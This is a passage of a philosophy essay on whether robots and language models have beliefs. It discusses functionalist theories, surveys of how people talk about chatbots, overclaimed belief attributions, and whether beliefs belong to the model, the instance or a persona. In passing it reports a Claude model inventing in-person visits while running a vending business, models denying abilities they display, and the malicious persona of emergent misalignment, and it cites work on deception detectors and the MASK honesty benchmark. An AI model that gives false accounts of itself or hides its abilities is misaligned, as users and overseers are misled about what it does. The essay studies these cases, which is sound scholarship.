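If this is right, a machine that can never be conscious has no beliefs at all, not even partial ones. A thin theorist will dispute premise 2, because the two beliefs about the glass have different consequences. Suppose someone also believes that H₂O contains hydrogen but does not know that water is H₂O. She can conclude that the glass contains hydrogen if she believes it contains H₂O, but not if she believes only that it contains water. Inferential integration can therefore distinguish the two beliefs without reference to experience.

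A defender of Searle's argument can answer that an interpreter could reinterpret "hydrogen" and every other concept together and still fit all the same inferences. Dennett allows such rival interpretations, but thinks they almost never matter in practice for systems as complex as people. Many philosophers find it incredible that there could be no fact about what they themselves are thinking. But they still have to defend premise 3 and explain how experience picks out one content, since the same mental image of a full glass could accompany either belief. Until someone explains this, the argument raises a difficulty about content for everyone, not only for those who attribute beliefs to machines.

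### Does belief require a human architecture?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend a psychofunctional theory, on which psychology, and not common sense, discovers the functional role of belief. On their view, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation, and the generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs tell us what that relation is. Most of their evidence comes from human psychology. A critic of machine belief could use their theory in this way:

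1. A state is a belief only if it obeys the psychological generalisations that govern human belief.
2. The states of present machines do not obey those generalisations.
3. Therefore, present machines have no beliefs.

One possible generalisation is that people feel discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance, when a belief conflicts with something else they think or have done, and that this discomfort often leads them to change the belief. A robot that never felt such discomfort, and simply corrected its record when it found the drawer empty, would not fit this generalisation. But it seems odd to deny that the robot has beliefs on the grounds that it revises them more sensibly than we do.

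The usual objection to premise 1 is that it is chauvinistic, and *AI Wellbeing* notes that some philosophers consider this objection serious. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and only later discover that their minds process information very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they are not intelligent. Schwitzgebel's example of "schmelief" makes a similar point about belief.

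Psychofunctionalists can avoid this result by describing the human generalisations more abstractly. For example, they could require that conflicts between representations tend to produce revision, without requiring discomfort. The Martians might then count as believers, but so might some machines, and premise 2 would need evidence about how particular machines work. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the mind stores beliefs in the same sense that other computational systems store representations, so their theory does not rule out computers as such. A more precise description of human psychology strengthens the case against machines, but makes it less plausible that every possible believer must fit that description.

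Those who appeal to architecture still have a good argument that it explains things that lists of dispositions do not. If a man sincerely says that all races are equal but crosses the street to avoid people of another race, a description of his dispositions only repeats what we have observed. The hypothesis that he has stored two conflicting beliefs, only one of which is accessible to speech, explains why he does both. A thin account that includes representation can accept this explanation. It only has to deny that every believer's memory is divided in this way.

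### Paralysis, cut wires and bare models

A thin account can use Block's distinction between a disposition and a capacity to respond to explain how a paralysed person can still meet the requirement of action production. A disposition has the form "if the system receives input i, it produces output o", while a capacity has the form "if the system is in internal state s and receives input i, it produces output o". For the paralysed person, s includes working nerves and muscles, so she retains the capacity to reach for a glass of water she believes is there, even though she has lost the disposition.

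McCarthy reasons similarly about a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this helps someone repair it and because we can regard it as a broken control system instead of a collection of parts. But s cannot include just any change, or the road map with a navigation system built around it would qualify too. The change should restore or connect something without supplying the abilities in question.

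A bare language model is a borderline case by this standard. The program that picks each token is very short and contains no information about Paris or penicillin, so adding it is more like reconnecting a wire than building a navigation system. But a paralysed person already has aims that her beliefs would serve, and it is unclear whether a bare model has any. It may acquire something like stable aims only through post-training, or when someone gives it a task.

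The table applies the three functions to each hard case. The final column gives the issue that a thin account's verdict mainly depends on.

| Case | Representation | Inferential integration | Action production | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Of one quantity | None | One switch | Whether belief requires inference and richer content |
| Lookup table | Of the whole conversation, without separate parts | None; the programmers did it in advance | Text, or movement in the robot version | Whether internal processes matter |
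| Bare language model | Good evidence on some subjects | Partial and dependent on context | None until a program picks tokens | Whether it has the capacity to act and any aims |
| Tool-using agent | In its activations, and in its notes if it uses them | Partial, with the ability to check results | Searches, code and messages | Whether the same states guide its words and actions |
| Pill-fetching robot | Of the pills and the room | Within its task | Movement and perhaps speech | Whether a narrow range of beliefs is enough |
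| Paralysed person | Yes | Yes | Capacity without movement | Whether capacity is enough |

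## What people mean when they say that a machine thinks or believes

Whether a thermostat or a tool-using agent has beliefs depends partly on what "belief" means, and philosophers often test claims about meaning against what people would say. Lewis built his definitions from platitudes that everyone knows, and Schwitzgebel appeals to what most people would say about an alien that recoils from plaid dungarees. Many people now say that chatbots think, know or believe things. A defender of a thin account can argue that this usage is evidence that "believe" already covers machines, but only if the speakers mean what they say.

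### Four readings of one remark

Suppose a nurse says, "The robot thinks the pills are in the drawer." She may mean this literally, as she would of a colleague. She may be speaking loosely or in metaphor, like someone who says that a fridge is angry. She may be joining in a pretence, like a child who says that a doll is hungry. Or she may be predicting, in shorthand, where the robot will go. Her words are the same in each case, so to tell which she means, an observer has to find out what else she would say and do.

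| Reading | Her answer to "Does it really think that?" | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "Yes", with reasons | She infers that it has made a mistake and will look elsewhere if someone corrects it |
| Loose or metaphorical | A plainer description, such as "its map is out of date" | She drops the word when precision matters |
| Pretence | "No", once she steps out of the game | She does not rely on the remark outside the game |
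| Shorthand for a prediction | "I only meant that it will go there" | She counts the remark as correct even if a timer sends the robot to the drawer |

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls an attribution "unironic" if the speaker intends it literally and would stand by it on reflection. Attributions to characters in a novel are "ironic". In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. He sought legal representation for it and lost his job. Someone who was only playing would hardly take such risks. Many users of companion chatbots are harder to classify, because they are partly playful or do not know how seriously they mean what they say.

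In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) offer several tests to show that ordinary talk about chatbots is not loose. Someone who says his fridge is angry with him will take it back when asked whether fridges get angry, but someone who says ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did, and may describe the route. People can also adjust loose talk with words like "roughly", as in "dinner will be ready in roughly an hour". But "Claude roughly answered my question" means the answer was imprecise, not that Claude did something a bit like answering. Finally, people say "Simon and ChatGPT both answered", and it would be odd if a single verb were literal for Simon and loose for ChatGPT.

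By these tests, "told" and "answered" are unlikely to be metaphorical. But Cappelen and Dever's dialogues are illustrations, not recorded conversations, and they do not use the word "believes". Someone who insists that ChatGPT told her the route might hesitate if asked whether it believes that the route is the quickest. The tests also count remarks as literal even when they require very little of the thing described. A visitor can say that a guide and a sign both told her where the exit was, and if challenged she will say that the sign really did, but her remark does not imply that the sign has a mind.

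### Make-believe with chatbots

Mallory (2023) makes the most developed case for the pretence reading, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mallory concludes that the output of existing chatbots is literally meaningless, but appeals to theories about conventions and causal relations to the world as well as theories about intentions. Yet people learn from this output, for example when they ask a phone's assistant for the capital of Burkina Faso.

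Mallory's solution draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In a game of make-believe, a prop is an object whose real properties determine what the players should imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana was grown for. Games can also teach people about the real world. Someone told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Similarly, a chatbot's text is a prop that leads users to imagine a character saying something. On this account, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, but a listener can set aside the assumption that Siri says things and still use the information about the film.

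Mallory reinterprets the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded. If she had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she should also have believed that she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. More plausibly, she wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters. A theatregoer can cry over a character without believing that anyone has died. Mallory accepts that some people really are mistaken, such as those who argue with a Twitter bot they believe is human.

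Looking at a speaker's other attitudes in this way reveals more than the words alone, and it suggests that no single reading fits everyone. A user who asks a chatbot to be a pirate is pretending, but when a programmer says that a model thinks she is using Windows, and then corrects the model so that her code will run, she is relying on her remark outside any pretence.

Cappelen and Dever object that people who talk to chatbots do not think they are pretending, and that pretence takes effort and comes to an end. They also argue that players have some freedom over what they pretend. When a stick that stands for a sword breaks, children can decide whether the sword has broken too, but nobody talking to a chatbot decides that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about Hitchcock films. This last objection is weak against make-believe that aims at information, since someone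 who uses Italy's boot shape to find Crotone is not free to move the town to the heel. It is harder to explain why so many people would sincerely deny that they are playing a game.

In practice, companies often design companion chatbots to wear down a user's detachment. Shevlin mentions their first-person pronouns and emotive language, and doubts that many people could keep treating such a system as a fictional character. He also asks why treating a chatbot as a character would predict its behaviour so well. We can predict characters in plays because authors and actors, who have minds, work out what the characters would do. A model's training on human writing may explain some of its predictability. Shevlin compares this with a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted between voices,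 better than later assistants with stable personalities. This is a reason to think some attributions may be true, but it does not show whether the people who make them are pretending.

### Researchers' attributions of confidence

Researchers also use this vocabulary, and they might be expected to choose their words more carefully. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine what scientists mean when they say that a model is, for instance, 75 percent confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Scientists measure this confidence in three main ways:

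- They ask the model how confident it is, and it answers "75%".
- They ask who directed the film 100 times and count how often it names Fincher. If it does so 95 times, they infer a confidence of about 95 percent.
- They ask whether the statement is true or false and read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "True".

Keeling and Street argue that scientists attribute to models confidence in propositions about films, science and much else, not only about which token comes next, so "confidence" is not just shorthand for the probability of a token. It might instead be shorthand for any useful number that researchers can get out of a model. An engineer who wants a warning label for unreliable answers needs only a well-calibrated number, whether or not it reflects a state of the model. But many of the researchers who developed these methods say that they want models to be honest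 about their own confidence, and point out that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. This worry makes sense only if they think that the model may have a confidence of its own that differs from the number it reports.

Keeling and Street conclude that scientists generally mean these attributions literally, though some may not. Comparing the three methods could be another way to check what a scientist means. If the methods give 75, 95 and 60 percent for the same model and question, a scientist who means "confidence" literally has to ask which figure, if any, is right, while one who uses the word as shorthand has measured three different things.

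A literal claim can be false. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, or credences, but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the usual methods might give wrong answers even if such states exist. A literal reading also doesn't settle what kind of state the scientists mean. Many philosophers treat a credence as a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, whereas microeconomists often treat it as a construct derived from a person's choices, so two researchers could both speak literally and still disagree about what would make their claims true.

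### What surveys have found

Surveys of the public have asked more often about consciousness than about belief, and the results depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of American adults that Cappelen and Dever cite, 10.5 percent thought that ChatGPT was sentient. Shevlin reports that the following year, Colombatto and Fleming gave people a description of consciousness and asked how probable it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds answered above zero. Colombatto and Fleming concluded that most people are willing to attribute some form of experience to language models, but someone who gives ChatGPT a one percent chance of being conscious has not really attributed consciousness to it.

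Shevlin also describes a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries. About a third said that they had at some point "believed their AI chatbot to be sentient or conscious". Adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, seemed to sway them more than expressions of empathy did. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea. The question covered any moment in the past, so some of those who said yes may have held the belief for only a few minutes.

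Chen, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment on a wider range of mental states in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*. They randomly assigned 489 American adults with little or no knowledge of AI to four groups, and kept 470 after excluding people who had failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Three of the groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools, or as companions. The fourth group watched nothing. Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as "reasoning about things", "holding beliefs" and "getting hungry", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly).

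The companion video raised the average rating to 3.37, compared with 2.89 for people who saw no video. The tool video (2.90) and the machine video (2.80) made no reliable difference. The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, including intelligence and knowing things. It raised the ratings of those five by about a point, from 4.13 to 5.12, but it also raised the ratings of the other 35, from 2.66 to 3.05.

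Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups, based mostly on how people in an earlier study had rated other beings and objects. Ratings averaged 4.68 for perception and thought, 2.63 for emotional and social capacities, and 1.66 for bodily ones. "Knowing things" was in the first group and "holding beliefs" in the second. People may therefore be readier to say that a model knows something than that it believes something, although a group's average doesn't show how people rated each item in it. Such a tendency would be a difficulty for the traditional view that knowledge is a kind of belief. But perhaps the phrase "holding beliefs" makes people think of religious and political convictions rather than ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is in France.

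The experiment has limits as a study of the concept of belief. All but 29 of the 470 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They judged what language models in general are capable of, not whether a particular model believed a particular thing, and they had no way to indicate whether they meant their ratings literally. The companion video may have raised the ratings by changing participants' view of what language models do, or only by making them more willing to use mental words. Only the second effect would be evidence about how people use those words.

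To learn about the concept, researchers would have to vary one fact about a machine at a time and hold the rest fixed. They could describe the pill-fetching robot to one group and the robot with the timer to another, and ask each group whether the robot believes that the pills are in the drawer. If people said yes equally often for both, their use of "believe" would not depend on representation. Other versions could remove the robot's ability to draw inferences, or state that it has no experiences. Researchers could then ask whether people meant their answers literally. Even a clear result would show only what speakers mean by "believe". They could all share a concept of belief that requires an inner life and also wrongly think that chatbots have one.

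### Shallow and deep concepts

Some concepts of mental states seem to apply only to beings that produce the state in a particular way. Shevlin calls these concepts "deep", and calls concepts "shallow" if they apply largely regardless of the mechanism. His example of a deep concept is mental imagery. People with aphantasia, perhaps 4 percent of the population, report little or no imagery. Many of them can still judge whether two shapes match when one is rotated, a task for which other people use imagery, and they tend to be slower but more accurate. We say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery, because the concept includes how a person does the task as well as whether she succeeds.

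Nausea is also deep because it involves particular bodily functions, so a machine is unlikely to have it unless someone reproduces them closely. Boredom might be shallower, because we can describe it roughly as having less stimulation than one would like. Shevlin suggests that belief and desire are shallow too. If so, learning that a language model multiplies matrices does not by itself show that it has no beliefs, just as learning about neurons does not show that people have none.

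One objection is that whether machines think or believe is just a matter of semantics. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that whether a computer can think is no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and we learn nothing about fluid mechanics from that difference in usage. Shevlin largely agrees but replies that the ordinary words still matter to the people who use them. For example, a user who wants to know whether a companion chatbot understands her may not be satisfied with a technical report.

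The distinction is useful, but it does not prove that belief is shallow. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who define belief by the psychological laws that govern it, would call belief fairly deep. One test of depth is whether people withdraw an attribution when they learn about the mechanism. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who had just learned that language models predict the next word rated the models about the same as people who had been shown nothing, which fits the idea that many mental concepts are shallow. But some participants may already have known how the models work. Ratings of bodily capacities did not fall reliably either, even though those concepts are probably deep. Those ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall.

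### Usage as defeasible evidence

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that people's readiness to attribute beliefs to language models should guide theories of belief. They compare "belief" with "plant". Biologists have corrected some ordinary uses of "plant", such as applying it to kelp, but they still relied on ordinary usage to judge roughly how broad the category should be. A category that included only some green plants would have left out too much of what people call plants. If people readily apply "belief" to language models, then theorists should, other things being equal, look for a category of belief broad enough to include them. Those who defend a narrower category have to explain why so many people are wrong.

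Critics can try to explain this in two ways. The first is what Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy:

1. If a model has some ability, it should do well on every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails some of these tasks.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

Models are known to fail on a changed version of a familiar riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash, the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son", and the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from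 this that they cannot reason. Grzankowski and colleagues add that critics need to say how closely a model's successes and failures must resemble a person's, which depends on what the ability in question is.

This defence works well against isolated failures but less well against the wider patterns of inconsistency that researchers have measured, because most people who say a chatbot believes something have not looked for such patterns. If they would withdraw the attribution after seeing them, their first judgement was poor evidence.

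The second strategy, which Grzankowski and colleagues call etiological, appeals to how a model came to produce its text. Critics say, for example, that the model only predicts the next token, so beliefs are not needed to explain what it writes. This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Often they do not compete, just as an account of a woman's neurons does not rule out an account of her reasons. Predicting the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem, so training on prediction may teach a model some logic. Also, "it predicts the next token" is true whatever text the model produces, so it does not help anyone foresee which questions the model will get wrong.

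According to other etiological arguments, a model's history rules out mental states, for example because the model never learned language by sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent its readers' intentions when developers train it on human preferences, and that cognitive scientists still dispute which histories are necessary for mental states.

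They accept that an etiological explanation can account for a model's statements that it feels something. Its training text is full of people describing their feelings, which would explain the words whether or not the model felt anything. The same applies to the phrase "I believe" in a model's output. Shevlin cites an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business. Claude's output included claims that it had visited an address in person and planned to make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie. A model's descriptions of itself are therefore weak evidence of its beliefs. But imitation of such phrases does not explain why a model's answers to many questions about a subject would fit together.

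Grzankowski and colleagues do not claim that an undemanding theory of belief, such as Fodor's, is true, so they also have to explain why it matters that a model meets the theory's conditions. They answer that the theory may be incomplete as an account of human belief and still pick out a real, simpler kind of mental state, which they call F-belief. Unlike quasi-belief, which may or may not be mental, F-belief is supposed to be a mental state by definition.

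This makes their conclusion easier to defend but connects it less closely to how people talk. People say that a chatbot believes something, not that it F-believes it. If they mean that it has the full human state, its having F-beliefs would explain why they say this but wouldn't make it true. Usage is also weaker evidence when it is easy to influence. If companies design chatbots to seem like people, and a five-minute video can change how people rate them, people may attribute beliefs to chatbots partly because of marketing.

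### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever think that ordinary observation supports a much stronger conclusion. They begin with the fact, as they see it, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They then argue, roughly, as follows:

1. ChatGPT reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic.
2. Anything that does this knows things about the topic.
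3. Anything that knows something believes it.
4. Therefore, ChatGPT has beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever use similar steps to conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, desires and plans as well as beliefs. They argue that answering is an action, actions come from intentions, intentions involve goals, and anything that can choose actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.

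Cappelen and Dever do not begin with a theory of belief, and they think doing so is usually a mistake. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we have a Mandarin speaker talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on the rules of the language. Cappelen and Dever treat answering questions as evidence of having a mind, not as part of what having a mind consists in. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to think he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could have ended up there. In the same way, they say, the mere possibility of something like Block's lookup table does not undermine the evidence that ChatGPT has a mind.

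Cappelen and Dever consider an opponent they call the atomist, who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions but refuses to infer that it knows anything. They reply that we make this inference all the time. Teachers take correct exam answers as evidence of knowledge, and anyone who rejects the inference only for machines needs to explain why.

A pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers to a great variety of arithmetic questions. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whom Mallory quotes, describes instrument readings as answers to questions. Someone who says that her calculator told her that 17 × 23 is 391 will probably not take it back when challenged. Yet few people would conclude that the calculator has beliefs about numbers. So either "answer" has a sense that does not imply knowledge, or calculators do not really answer questions and the test of whether people retract a remark is unreliable.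 Cappelen and Dever could point out that ChatGPT also explains its answers, accepts corrections and makes suggestions. That is a good reply, but it relies on how ChatGPT's abilities fit together, which a functional theory of belief tries to describe.

They also argue that people are excellent at detecting minds. If pressed, they would put our accuracy at well over 99 percent, since we almost never mistake a person for a mindless object or a refrigerator for a thinker. But this record comes mostly from people, animals and ordinary objects. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain machine has a mind, and that an observer would recognise a mind 99 percent of the time. If the observer would mistake a mindless machine for a minded one only 1 percent of the time, as with refrigerators, a verdict of "it has a mind" should raise her probability to

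(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98.

But a system trained on human writing to converse as people do might get the same verdict 90 percent of the time even if it had no mind. The probability should then rise only to

(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.32.

Cappelen and Dever reply that people soon saw through ELIZA and have now talked to language models for far longer. Longer conversations help because they expose canned replies and failures of memory. But they would not reveal the lack of a mind in a system that talked well, and the two sides disagree partly about whether such a system is possible.

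The conclusion also becomes less certain with each added step. Suppose each step has a 90 percent chance of holding for a machine, given the ones before it. The two steps from answering to believing then have an 81 percent chance (0.9²) of both holding, and the four steps from answering to reasoning, by way of actions, intentions and goals, have about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴). Someone could therefore accept that ChatGPT has beliefs and be much less sure about the rest. Cappelen and Dever also describe a "humanist" opponent, who accepts the links in general but thinks that machines are too unlike us to have states such as knowledge. The humanist has to say which difference matters and why, and the usual candidates are those that divide thin accounts from demanding ones.

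### Whether "believe" will change its meaning

Schwitzgebel predicts that the word "believe" will shift to cover robots. His story of Trina and Jordan suggests that this will happen because people want a single word for what two very different minds have in common. If robots come to fetch things, report what they find and correct their mistakes in every hospital, nurses will need a quick way to say what a robot takes to be the case, and they already have the word "believe". "Fly" covers aeroplanes as well as birds for much the same reason. Such a change is not inevitable, though, since English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim.

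Cappelen and Dever cite a 2024 study of more than 600,000 research papers, in which Cheng and colleagues found that humanlike descriptions of technology had become more common over time, especially in papers about language models. Chen and colleagues report that people attribute more mental capacities to language models than people in a 2017 study did to computers and robots. But language models can do far more than those earlier machines could, so people may be attributing more to them without having changed what they mean by words like "think" and "believe".

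Suppose someone in 1990 said no robot believes anything, and someone in 2040 says many robots do. If robots have changed and the meaning of "believe" has not, both could be right about the robots of their own time. If only the meaning has changed, both could still be right, but they would not be disagreeing, and the later speaker would have discovered nothing new about robots. So even if everyone comes to say that robots believe things, robots might not have what people now call beliefs.

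## When a belief attribution claims too much

Speakers and hearers can also understand "believes" differently within a single conversation. Suppose an engineer has tested the pill-fetching robot only by asking it where the pills are, and it named the drawer where it last saw them. She tells the ward staff that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer. A nurse concludes that the robot will go there when the pills are due, that it will give a visitor the same answer if the question is worded differently, and that it will look elsewhere if someone corrects it. All of this may be true, but the engineer has tested none of it. Her attribution is an overclaim because it leads hearers to expect more than her evidence supports.

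The nurse's inference is understandable because, in people, the functions of belief usually go together, so one is good evidence of the others. If 98 out of 100 colleagues who say the pills are in the drawer would also go there to fetch them, she can rely on what a colleague says. If only 60 out of 100 robots that give this answer would go to the drawer, the same reasoning makes her 38 percentage points too confident that a robot would go there.

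An overclaim can be true. If the robot does everything the nurse expects, the engineer was right by luck. A false attribution can also be harmless. Technicians who all know about the timer can say that the second robot "thinks the pills are in the drawer" and expect only that it will go to the drawer at eight. The truth of an attribution depends on the machine, but whether it claims too much also depends on what the speaker has found out and what the hearers will conclude.

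### Wishful mnemonics

AI researchers had this problem with their own programs long before chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) mocked several of their bad habits, including one he called "wishful mnemonics". In a short essay about the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine explains that a wishful mnemonic is a name that describes what the programmer would like part of a program to do, not what it does. A routine called UNDERSTAND might only look up words in a list, but readers of the program, including its author, can easily assume that it does more.

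*Truly Part of You* quotes McDermott's test of replacing a program's English labels with meaningless symbols. Some programs of McDermott's time stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Replacing the second label gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". The program works exactly as before, so if only the first version impressed us, we were responding to the English words.

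Renaming a variable can test whether it should be called a belief. Suppose a robot's programmer has named a variable PILLS-BELIEF, and someone renames it G1073. An engineer may still find that G1073 changes when the camera records someone moving the pills, that the route planner reads it, and that the robot combines it with a map to choose where to go. On a thin account, those connections justify calling it a belief. If nothing reads G1073, the name PILLS-BELIEF was unjustified. Lewis's method works in the same way, by replacing mental terms with variables.

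*AI Wellbeing* describes a more complicated case, the language agents that Park and colleagues (2023) built to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a "memory stream" of English sentences, which *AI Wellbeing* counts as its beliefs. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers. Renaming the memory stream would not affect any of this, because the program would still pass the relevant sentences to the language model that makes the plans. But if the words in those sentences were replaced with random symbols, the model could not plan the party. The English labels in the programs McDermott criticised affected only the human reader, whereas the English words in the memory stream also affect what the machine does.

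A word with a clear technical definition can also mislead people. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests that a belief will generally be a part of a model's state that has high mutual information with an agent's past observations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. If the camera is equally likely to have filmed the pills going into the drawer or the cupboard, a record that always matches what it filmed carries 1 bit. A record that matches 90 percent of the time, whichever location it filmed, carries 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, where H is the function from Dennett's example of the grid. The unread archive of camera footage also carries 1 bit. If someone measured only mutual information and announced that the archive contained a belief, the announcement would fit the definition, but people would wrongly expect the robot to use the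 footage.

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), a comic dialogue on a statistics blog, shows how a belief attribution can seem to claim more than the speaker means. A speaker describing a study of medical decisions by language models mentions the models' beliefs, and the audience objects that models do not have beliefs as people do. Eventually someone asks whether the speaker just means a probability distribution, as in decision theory, and the speaker says yes. "Belief" is the conventional name for such a distribution, and Jessica remarks in the comments that she has never seen anyone object when theorists apply the term to idealised rational agents. Unlike a seminar audience, most people who read "AI believes patient is ill" in a headline cannot ask what the writer means.

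### From one way of asking to every way

Some speakers claim too much because they have checked for a belief in only one way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that models sometimes deny having abilities that they show in other contexts, perhaps because developers have trained them to refuse certain requests. Suppose a model says that it cannot open web pages, then opens one when a task requires it. Saying that the model believes it can't open web pages fits its answers to direct questions, but would lead people to expect that it never tries.

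*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes some precautions against this. MASK tests honesty, so it has to establish what a model believes before comparing this with what the model states. The researchers ask about each proposition three times in neutral wording, and they add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. When the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. For numerical questions, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, they only repeat the question.

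Five matching answers are much better evidence than one, but a model can give them and still be quite inconsistent. If a model gives the same answer to a fraction q of all reasonable wordings, the chance that it gives that answer to five randomly chosen wordings is q⁵. For q = 0.8, this is about 0.33, so a model that answers differently on one wording in five would still pass about a third of the time. If the three repetitions count as one wording, leaving three wordings in all, the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 0.51.

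All five questions are also neutral, so the results support a statement such as "when nobody is pressing it, the model consistently answers that p". Saying "it believes that p" suggests that the model will also give that answer to a user who insists on the opposite, which models have often failed to do.

### From one conversation or character to the model

A nurse who says that the robot believes something has one particular robot in mind. A language model's weights may be serving thousands of conversations at once, so it is less clear what has the belief. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the main candidates:

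- The model itself, which is the abstract function that its architecture and weights define. Chalmers objects that it does not change during a conversation and that it behaves very differently in different contexts.
- The hardware that runs it. But a company may process one turn of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip can handle many conversations at once.
- The virtual instance, which is what "instance" has meant so far, whatever hardware it runs on.
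- The thread, which is a series of virtual instances that take over the same conversation from one another.

When a chatbot service switches models halfway through a conversation, the thread continues but the instance changes. Chalmers favours the thread, so on his view the user is still talking to the same thing. Beckmann and Butlin think that one possible mind has replaced another. As a transformer processes each token, it stores information that later tokens can draw on. After 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 such connections to earlier tokens, from eight attention heads in each of 80 layers. These connections can carry plans as well as facts. When Anthropic's Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude started the line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". A different model that took over after the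 first two words would receive only the text, and might plan to end with "habit".

How switching models mid-conversation affects beliefs depends on whether the information is in the text. If the user has typed that the pills are in the cupboard, the new model can read this and form a similar state. If the old model had worked out who moved them but not yet written it down, the new one might reach a different conclusion. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further, arguing that the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected for anything to persist through it, even without a switch. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks the stored connections.

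People can reasonably say that "the model" believes Paris is the capital of France if they mean that nearly every instance does. But they cannot reasonably say that it believes Mr Hale is allergic to penicillin when only the instance with his chart has any information about him.

A single instance can also play characters. A model playing a ghost may write that it died in 1843, but nobody should report this as the model's belief. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) presented language models as able to play any of a wide repertoire of characters, which might suggest that there is no lasting believer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes examples in which the boundary between model and character is unclear. When prompts gave Llama 3.3 70B a human profession and asked about its nature, one answer was that it was a large language model but also an engineer, and another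 was that it was not a language model.

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such roles from what they call personas, which are stable sets of dispositions that recur in different conversations and look like a character with its own beliefs and values. One persona is the helpful assistant. Another is the malicious character that can appear when developers train a model further on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that convincing historical roles leave a model's internal representations of truth largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changes them more broadly.

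A model's internal state could help decide whether a belief belongs to the model instance or only to the character it is playing. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin might defend a Victorian theory of heredity. If its internal state still represents the theory as false, there is good reason to attribute the belief only to the character. If the internal state changes too, it is much harder to defend a distinction between the character's belief and the instance's.

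Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had gradually drifted from its usual assistant persona into that of a conscious being. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then kept the text the same but shifted the stored activations from the model's own earlier turns slightly towards the assistant persona, and it called itself a language model all ten times. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that "Qwen believes it is a ghost" would claim too much about the model and perhaps even about the instance, since a modest change to one part of its stored state reversed the answer.

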